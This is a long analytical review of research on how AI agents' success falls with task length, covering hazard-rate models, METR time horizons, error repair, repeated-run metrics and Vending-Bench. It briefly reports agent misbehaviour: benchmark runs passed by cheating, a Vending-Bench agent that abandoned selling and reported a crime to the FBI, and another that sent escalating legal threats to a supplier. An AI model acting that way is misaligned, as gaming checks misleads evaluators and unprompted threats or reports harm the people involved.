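The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon should be the same for every agent, however capable it is. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 99% horizon would be 51 seconds. Its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, or 0.25 of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

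A ratio above 0.32 would mean a steeper curve, on which the agent does well on short tasks but its success rate drops quickly as tasks get longer. The cause would be either that agents become more error-prone as they go on or that longer tasks are harder per minute. A ratio below 0.32 means a flatter curve, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on very long ones. Flatter curves are harder to interpret because repairs and differences between tasks can both produce them.

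### Repairing errors

Suppose the agent makes a mistake at each step with probability $e$ and repairs it right away with probability $r$. It then gets through a step with probability $1 - e(1-r)$, and through $n$ steps with probability

$$P(n) = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

With an error rate of 2% per step, an agent's chance of completing 50 steps is about 36% without repair, 49% if it repairs 30% of its mistakes, and 82% if it repairs 80%. An agent that repairs 80% of its mistakes can run about five times as many steps before its chance of success falls to 50%, the same benefit as making a fifth as many mistakes.

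Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as sending an email to the wrong person. If one mistake in ten is like this, the share of mistakes that get repaired, $r$, can't exceed 0.9, and repair can lengthen runs at most about tenfold. Lengthening them further requires the agent to make fewer mistakes or the harness to block mistakes before they take effect.

Researchers can't tell from success rates alone what share of its mistakes an agent repairs, because the formula depends only on the product $e(1-r)$. An agent that makes mistakes at 0.4% of steps and repairs none has the same curve as one that makes them at 2% and repairs 80%. Distinguishing the two requires records of each mistake and whether the agent repaired it.

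Repairing errors immediately stretches the curve but leaves the ratio of horizons at 0.32, while repairing them later flattens the curve. If a sound run goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and the agent fixes a broken run with probability $q$ at each later step, the share of sound runs levels off at $q/(e+q)$ instead of falling to zero. With $e = 0.02$ and $q = 0.05$, that share is 71%. An agent that runs the full test suite before it finishes can make such late repairs, including to errors made hours earlier.

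Ord suggested that better error correction could explain why people succeed at long tasks more often than a constant hazard would predict. The people in METR's data succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would predict 0.4%. Ord gives 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, when a constant hazard requires squaring it. Ord's other explanation was that METR had combined people of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly even if none of them corrected a mistake.

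### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The same effect appears when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 30 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate on tasks of $t$ hours is

$$S(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,2^{-t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,2^{-t/30}.$$

The 50% horizon is about 3.6 hours and the 80% horizon about 0.7 hours, a ratio of 0.19. The agent's hazard is constant on each task but appears to fall over time when the tasks are combined. About 26% of runs fail in the first hour, but 4% of those still going fail in the sixth, because by then nearly all the remaining runs are on easy tasks. At 30 hours the agent succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an agent with a single half-life of 3.6 hours.

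Mixing constant hazards can only lower the ratio, so a value reliably above 0.32 would rule out this explanation. A mean pass rate can't identify the mix either, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains. An average of 50% could come from an agent that succeeds half the time on every task, or from one that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. Differences between tasks also affect what an 80% horizon means. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalyzes METR's data and reports that allowing for these differences changes the estimated horizon by about a factor of ten.

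Ord had warned in a footnote that a mix of tasks could make a constant hazard look like a falling one. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, Ord nevertheless concluded that agents' hazards do fall during a task. The new evidence was a fit of METR's data to a Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

where $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ the shape. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is lower and rises if it is higher. The fitted values were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows how much this matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

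| | Constant hazard ($k = 1$) | Falling hazard ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% horizon | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. Ord therefore considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain, although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

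A fitted $k$ can be below 1 even if the hazard doesn't fall within any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mix of tasks with different constant hazards can produce any Weibull curve with $k$ at or below 1. If METR's log-logistic curve is right, such a mix can also produce the curve of any agent whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Even hazards that rise during every task can produce such a curve if the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

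Repeated runs of the same tasks can help show whether the hazard is constant during a task. In the example with two half-lives, a single run of a 3.6-hour task succeeds 50% of the time, and two runs of the same task both succeed 43% of the time. A single run reaches 43% at 7.3 hours, twice the length, because under a constant hazard two short runs carry the same total risk as one run twice as long. If the hazard rose during a task, the long run would be riskier than the two short ones, so the single-run curve would reach 43% before 7.3 hours. It would reach 43% later if the hazard fell.

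Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence that hazards decline within tasks. In METR's first data release, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models. In the second release, three of the five strong models with suitable data showed a rise, but none of the ten strongest models did when Zhao used only tasks with times measured from human attempts. The test assumes that runs of a task are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, and neither assumption can be verified with METR's data.

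A rising estimate could mean either that agents become more error-prone as they work or that a ten-hour task demands more than ten times as much from them as a one-hour task. Each METR task comes in only one length, so telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that makes the same task longer.

### Sinha and colleagues' experiments

Sinha and colleagues built a task that could be made longer without becoming more complicated. They gave a language model a dictionary that assigned each word a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so the experiment tested only whether the model could carry out the steps.

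They tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

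Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop wasn't simply old mistakes carried forward.

To find the cause, the researchers gave the models invented histories with a controlled share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the whole history was correct, so length alone reduced it somewhat. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this second effect **self-conditioning**, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make errors when its history contains its own earlier ones. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history but still became less accurate when the history contained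 errors.

Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because until then the history contains no errors. If one mistake ruins the run, as the compounding formula assumes, self-conditioning makes no difference to the success rate. It matters when recovery is possible, because an agent that could have repaired one mistake may soon have several to repair.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which reason at length before answering, showed no self-conditioning even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers, or that it may help that their earlier reasoning is no longer in the history. Telling models to recheck their previous totals gave mixed results. Keeping only the most recent turns worked well, but this task requires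 only the latest total, and an agent that has to keep a promise from last week can't discard its history so easily.

Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without thinking, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add more than six.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Because adding numbers is very different from real work, Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know how to do the step.

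### Later findings

Different parts of the same step can fail at very different rates. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time with thinking off. For each record, the model had to update a counter, add two numbers and recognize whether the record had appeared before. The counter was right in all 8,000 steps, and addition errors showed no clear increase. But the risk of a first error in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second.

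Much of that rise came from the task getting harder. Later in the run, the model had to remember records from up to 300 steps earlier, and it had more old records to confuse with new ones. It missed no more duplicates from 5 or 40 steps back than it had earlier in the run. Real tasks probably get harder in the same way, since the last files in a migration have to fit with everything the agent has already changed. So a rising error rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is getting worse.

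Serval also added 10 to the counter partway through a run to test whether the model would detect a wrong value in its own history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When every later message included the correct value, the model returned to the right count within two steps. The repair rate $r$ was thus zero or nearly one, depending on whether the surrounding software supplied the correct value.

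Two papers report that failure grows faster than the compounding formula predicts, but neither establishes it. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. Average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones and 51% on long ones, and was 52% on very long ones. For most of the models, the early drop is steeper than the formula predicts, but the curve then flattens. The paper attributes the steep drop to agents persisting in their mistakes, but the formula already assumes that no agent ever recovers, so this can't be the reason. Clustered mistakes would raise the success rate, because the same total number of mistakes would leave more runs with none.

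*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But these averages include steps taken after an agent's first mistake, and the paper also finds that agents rarely recover from one. The drop could therefore come from agents that had already gone wrong. A better test would count only first mistakes, among runs that had none up to that point.

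The newest models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for working 3D scenes. On one set of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its short-task score. The same model's score fell least when it ran in Codex, so the harness also affects how steeply scores fall. It is unclear from these scores whether the model became less accurate or just had more parts to fit together.

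Removing errors from the history helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, but it can reduce accuracy when the errors also remain outside the history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong meal in a weekly schedule, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When they added a note that accurately described the mistake and gave the right value, the models got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note. When they instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the right value, but left the wrong one in the plan, the share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%. In the running-sum task, the total existed only in the history, so correcting the history also fixed the error. An agent that edits files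 or databases has to fix those as well, and a summary that leaves out the mistake makes it less likely to do so.

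## Success by task length and across repeated runs

Ord's constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The ratios in METR's data are lower, partly because of how METR estimates the two horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on a set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, combined RE-Bench with HCAST, another collection of timed tasks, and 66 new, shorter tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are contractors with about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful contractors' times, or an expert's estimate where METR has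 no reliable times. The contractors don't know the project when they start, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code would probably be faster.

METR then has the agent attempt each task six times, within limits on tokens and time. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for runs in which the agent passed by cheating.

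Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $P(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$T_{80} = T_{50} \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. Both horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% horizon also depends on how the agent did on tasks much longer than an hour. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

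A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they can complete. METR also requires a task to be a single connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Likewise, a migration of 500 unrelated files is a collection of short tasks, and the agent's time horizon doesn't directly give its chance of getting all of them right.

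### The predicted and measured ratios

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Ord used to check the prediction, had a ratio of 0.25. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures for two later models. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. GPT-5 had horizons of 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. A constant hazard would have put its 80% horizon at 44 minutes. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a ratio of only about 0.09. Claude Mythos Preview's ratio is at most about 0.19, because METR gives its 50% horizon only as "at least 16 hours".

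These ratios are noisy, and they aren't independent because the models attempted many of the same tasks. But they are all below 0.32. Agents fail more of the short tasks and pass more of the long ones than a constant hazard rate would predict from their 50% horizons.

A rising error rate alone would have the opposite effect. The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for an agent. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. Zhao proved that a mix of difficulties can produce ratios this low even if the hazard is constant on each task.

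Another possibility is that human time is a poor measure of difficulty in part of the range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For these systems, 30-minute tasks were barely harder than two-minute tasks. This makes an 80% horizon of 25 minutes hard to interpret. If a model passes slightly more than 80% of the tasks between two and 30 minutes, its true 80% horizon is above 30 minutes, but if it passes slightly less than 80%, its true horizon is below two minutes.

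Errors in the human times could also lower the ratio. If METR has overestimated the length of some tasks and underestimated others, the fitted curve of success against task length will be too flat. Overestimating all the lengths by the same factor would lengthen both horizons but not change their ratio.

Late repairs are another possible explanation, although Zhao compared repeated runs and found no evidence that the hazard declines over the course of a task. The ratio alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

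OpenAI's records of its own research work show a similar pattern outside a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the second group of tasks is about twice as long as the first, a constant hazard would give success rates of 5% in March and 21% in October for the longer tasks, well below OpenAI's estimates. The kind of work again made a large difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times itself.

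### Why the measure has reached its ceiling

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it passes. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR (2026) enlarged the set in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, but the enlarged set has very few tasks that take 16 hours or more. When an agent passes most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of results.

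METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy". After adding Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends mostly on how METR scores cheating. It is 11 hours if runs with cheating count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure, almost seven working weeks, is far outside the range where METR trusts its measurements. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who needs the task done.

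*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a further METR update, published in November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some of the work but were weaker where it required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Longer tasks can extend the range of time horizons that can be measured, but having three people attempt a 100-hour task takes up to 300 hours of skilled work, and all three might fail to finish.

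The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to account for uncertainty in human completion times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

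A horizon measured on METR's tasks is also a poor guide to how long a job one can safely hand to an agent at work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score them, they involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. The agent that waited for Alex Turner failed at the kind of thing these tasks mostly leave out. OpenAI's agents still succeeded at fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, months after METR had estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. The two figures involve different models and different ways of judging success, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of messier work alone. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October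 than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Those forecasts extrapolate METR's data, so the slower growth is better evidence against the extrapolations than against the measurements.

### What repeated runs add

A 50% or 80% success rate doesn't tell a user whether the agent will do the same job correctly every time. Pass^k, the probability that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, addresses this. For a benchmark with $N$ tasks, where the agent succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$, it is

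$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}.$$

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed on the same task. Suppose both succeed in 80% of runs. The first has an 80% chance of success on every task, while the second always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Failure is random across runs | The same tasks always fail |
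|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| Eight runs of the same task all succeed | 17% | 80% |
| At least one of two attempts succeeds | 96% | 80% |
| Eight different tasks all succeed | 17% | 17% |

If an agent fails at random, retrying helps a user who can recognize a bad result, but one successful trial doesn't mean the next run will succeed. If it always fails the same tasks, retrying is useless, but a trial run shows which tasks it can do, and the user can give the others to a person. This second kind of agent is a good choice for a report that has to go out every morning, if it can produce that report.

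The last row matters for long runs because a long job usually consists of different pieces, whereas pass^k measures repeated attempts at the same task. If those pieces are drawn at random from the tasks the two agents were tested on, both agents have the same 17% chance of getting eight pieces right. The second agent's consistency helps only if someone knows in advance which pieces it can't do.

Real agents fall between the two cases. On retail tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k, GPT-4o succeeded in a single run 61% of the time and in all eight of eight runs 25% of the time. The eight-run rate would have been 2% if failures were independent across runs, and 61% if the same tasks failed every time.

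### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that it hasn't. They borrow four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous, and define twelve metrics for them.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and cost | Outcomes vary for all models; agents choose similar actions but in a different order |
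| Robustness | Whether success survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope with faults and new formats; many still do worse when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates good runs from bad ones, plus a combined score | Confidence matches success better in recent models, but separates good runs from bad ones better only on τ-bench |
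| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmarks were GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and the airline part of τ-bench, limited to the 26 of 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each agent ran every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked agents to rate their own confidence after finishing. They used a language model to judge safety violations.

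Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare but serious harm.

How much weight this finding can bear depends on how they score consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of the runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$. The score is 1 if every run succeeds, and also 1 if every run fails. It is 0 when the runs split evenly. (With only five runs, an agent whose results are coin flips would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes agree by chance.)

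An agent can therefore become more accurate but score lower on outcome consistency. An agent that always solves 20% of the tasks and never solves the others has an outcome consistency of 1, and it completes 20% of the tasks eight times in a row. A better agent might always solve 60% of the tasks and have a 50% chance of solving each of the others. Its accuracy is 80% and it completes about 60% of the tasks eight times in a row, but its outcome consistency is 0.6, before allowing for the small number of runs. Most users would want the second agent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary because they know more ways to solve a task. Some of the difference could instead come from smaller models failing the same tasks every time.

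Their predictability score is biased in the opposite direction. An agent that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence gets 0.75, while one that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence gets about 0.95. Greater accuracy raises this part of the overall score even if the agent is no better at recognizing its own failures.

The study therefore shows that newer agents still often fail at tasks they have solved before, but it doesn't show that a user's chance of getting the same task done every time has stagnated. Showing that would require comparing pass^k over the same 24 months. Rabanser and colleagues also address the related objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. They point out that this is certain only at perfect accuracy. For example, two agents that are both right 80% of the time can still fail in very different ways.

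Benchmark errors can also make agents look unreliable. When the researchers added the flawed τ-bench tasks back, the agents seemed more overconfident, partly because a wrong answer key can mark a correct solution as a failure. An earlier preprint also contained a mistake in its calculation of outcome consistency, which the conference version corrects.

The paper provides limited evidence about long runs. Both benchmarks consist of fairly short tasks, each was run with a single harness, and it lists reliability over long runs with stored state as future work. For most models, costs varied more between runs on the harder GAIA tasks, which matters when budgeting for long jobs.

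### Longer tasks in *Beyond pass@1*

*Beyond pass@1*, from April 2026, varies task length. Its 396 tasks are split evenly among those that take a person up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and more than two hours. Each group has equal numbers of software, web research and document tasks. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses.

The paper defines its "reliability decay curve" as pass^k for each group of tasks, but its main tables report success in a single run. The tables therefore show how capability falls as tasks get longer, but not whether repeated runs become less consistent. They also show that scores on short tasks can be a poor guide to scores on longer ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B both had success rates of about 75% on the shortest tasks, but on the longest tasks Llama's rate was 55% and Qwen3's was 34%.

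The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. The paper gives partial credit for finished subtasks, and the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest. For document tasks, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need just four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. This is more evidence that grouping tasks by human time mixes easy and hard ones.

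Another measure compares the variance in success rates between tasks in the two longer groups with that in the two shorter ones. From the shorter groups to the longer ones, the variance more than doubled for the four strongest models and shrank for the weakest. The paper interprets an increase as a sign of capability, but most of the change follows from the change in average success rates. When nearly every task has a success rate of 0 or 1, the variance is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average. MiniMax M2.5's average fell from 94% to 83%, which alone would multiply the variance by about 2.4, and the measured figure was 2.6.

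The measure of "meltdown", meaning a collapse into incoherent behavior, has a more serious problem. It looks at five tool calls at a time and calculates the entropy of the mix of tools,

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of calls that went to tool $i$. A run counts as a meltdown when $H$ rises above 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. Five calls can exceed that threshold only if they include at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the file again has an entropy of 1.92 bits, although this is a sensible way to fix a bug. An agent that repeats the same call forever has an entropy of zero. The Alex Turner run, with its 81 identical waiting messages, would not have counted as a meltdown at that stage.

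This probably explains the paper's surprising result that two of the best models melted down most often. DeepSeek V3 did so in 19% of runs on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, while several weaker models never did. The paper attributes the stronger models' meltdowns to their trying more ambitious strategies, which sometimes become uncontrolled. The measure can't distinguish such a run from one where the agent competently uses several tools, so it gives little reason to interrupt an agent.

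The paper also recommends splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimates that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 80% on the longest tasks to the 93% it achieves on the shortest. But every piece has to succeed, and four pieces at 93% each would all succeed only about 75% of the time, less than the original 80%. Splitting a task helps if someone can check each piece and repeat the ones that failed, or if the pieces are much easier than the shortest tasks in the benchmark.

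### The memory-augmented harness

The second harness in *Beyond pass@1* gave the agent a notepad. The agent could save notes with a tool call, and the harness included all of them in the model's instructions at every later step. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, the notepad did not improve any model's partial-credit score. Scores fell by about 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kimi K2.5's score fell by 0.14 and Mistral 24B's by 0.13, while MiniMax M2.5's did not change.

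The paper counts six models as harmed by the notepad and four as unaffected, but the line between the two groups is unclear. A loss of 0.03 counts as no effect for DeepSeek V3 but as harm for GLM-4.5 Air. Mistral Nemo gained 0.05 with the notepad in a smaller trial of 19 tasks but lost 0.06 in the full study. The overall trend toward harm is more convincing than the result for any one model.

The notepad used extra tokens and had little chance to help in this experiment. The harness already sent the model the conversation history at every step, so notes mostly repeated what the model could still read. No run had to continue in a new session, where notes would have been the only record of earlier work. Each run had a budget of 120,000 input tokens. If that budget covers the combined input to all calls, as the description suggests, an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step would use it up after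 about 15 calls even without notes. Resending notes at every step would end the run sooner.

The paper suggests the same cause, that notes use up steps and context, but it didn't test this by rerunning the tasks with a larger budget. It also tested only one kind of memory, in which the model decides what to save and the harness never removes anything. All ten were open models, and the Qwen3 models ran with extended thinking turned off.

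The result is a good reason not to add a growing notepad to an agent that still has its full history and works within a tight token budget. It doesn't apply to an onboarding agent that pauses for a week, or to a coding agent whose harness has compacted its early instructions. For those agents, the relevant comparison is between notes and no record at all, or between different kinds of notes after the same loss of history.

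## Experiments on accumulated context, code and commitments

The agents in *Beyond pass@1* kept their full history. On a longer job, an agent loses old text from its context window, but the files it has written stay on disk and the orders it has placed stay in force. Context, files and orders usually build up together, so it's hard to tell which caused a failure. Two benchmarks partly separate them. Vending-Bench caps the text an agent can see while its dealings with suppliers continue for months of simulated time. SlopCodeBench wipes the conversation between stages of a programming job, so only the agent's files carry over.

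### A simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to keep. To sell anything, the agent has to find a wholesaler through a web search, ask what it stocks and email an order with a delivery address and an account number. GPT-4o writes the wholesaler's replies, using real information about the company. The goods reach a storeroom a few days later, and the agent then tells a sub-agent, which stands in for a person doing the physical work, to load the machine. A formula sets each day's sales from the price, weekday, season and weather.

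Each of these jobs is easy, but keeping track of them for months is hard. Backlund and Petersson call this ability long-term coherence. Chen and colleagues define coherence as acting on a single evolving picture of the goal and plan, without silently drifting from it or forgetting earlier commitments.

A run lasts 2,000 messages unless the agent fails to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. It typically takes five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens. The harness gives the agent only the most recent history, up to 30,000 tokens at a time, so most of the 25 million must be the same text sent repeatedly. The agent can save older information in a scratchpad or one of two databases, but must look it up itself.

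Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models tested in early 2025, averaged a final net worth of $2,218. One person, who also started with no knowledge of the task, finished with $844. But Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in the worst run it sold nothing.

In its best run, Sonnet kept track of each product's remaining stock and average daily sales, and identified that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it told the sub-agent to load goods that hadn't arrived. It treated the errors as a system failure, looked for a support team that didn't exist and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued to come out of its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. The harness kept prompting it to continue, but it never went back to selling.

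Most of the collapses started when the agent tried to load goods on the morning of the supplier's expected delivery date, although they might not arrive until later. The sub-agent then reported an error. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, concluded that the supplier had taken its money, and sent legal threats every day, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. After a similar mistake, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of tools instead of calling them.

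These agents had the delivery date right but were wrong about whether the goods had arrived, and they acted on that false belief for weeks. A person would probably have checked the storeroom again on the afternoon of the delivery. In one run, an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure but recovered more than 800 messages later, when it noticed the date on a delivery email, realized the goods had arrived and started selling again.

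### Context length and collapse

The agents may have collapsed because they had too much text to read. Sinha and colleagues had found that length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Backlund and Petersson tested this explanation in two ways.

GPT-4o mini agents first ran with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger windows did worse, which fits the idea that extra text is a distraction. But each setting had only five runs, and results varied even within a setting. With 30,000 tokens, two runs made money and the other three failed early. The difference between settings could therefore easily be due to chance.

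They also compared the day each model stopped selling with the day its context window filled up, after which the amount of history it received stopped growing. The table gives averages over each model's runs.

| Model | Final net worth | Day sales stopped | Day the window filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | 35 | 33 |
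| GPT-4o mini | $582 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The correlation between the two dates is 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input can't be the whole explanation. The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is weak support for it because it rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model's average and worst net worth are also identical to the cent, so its figures may come from a single run.

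A high correlation wouldn't show that a full window causes collapse either. An agent that spends many messages on each simulated day fills its window early, but anything else that happens after a given number of messages also comes early. The timing is better evidence. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its own did.

This evidence doesn't rule out forgetting as a cause of failure. Once the context window is full, the harness drops an old message for every new one, so an agent that fails because it has lost an important fact would fail after the window fills, as seven of the nine models did. Some agents did forget orders, but the run records, which are more informative than the timing of the failures, mostly show agents misjudging recent events.

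Sonnet also made poor use of the tools for saving information. It wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day but never read one back.

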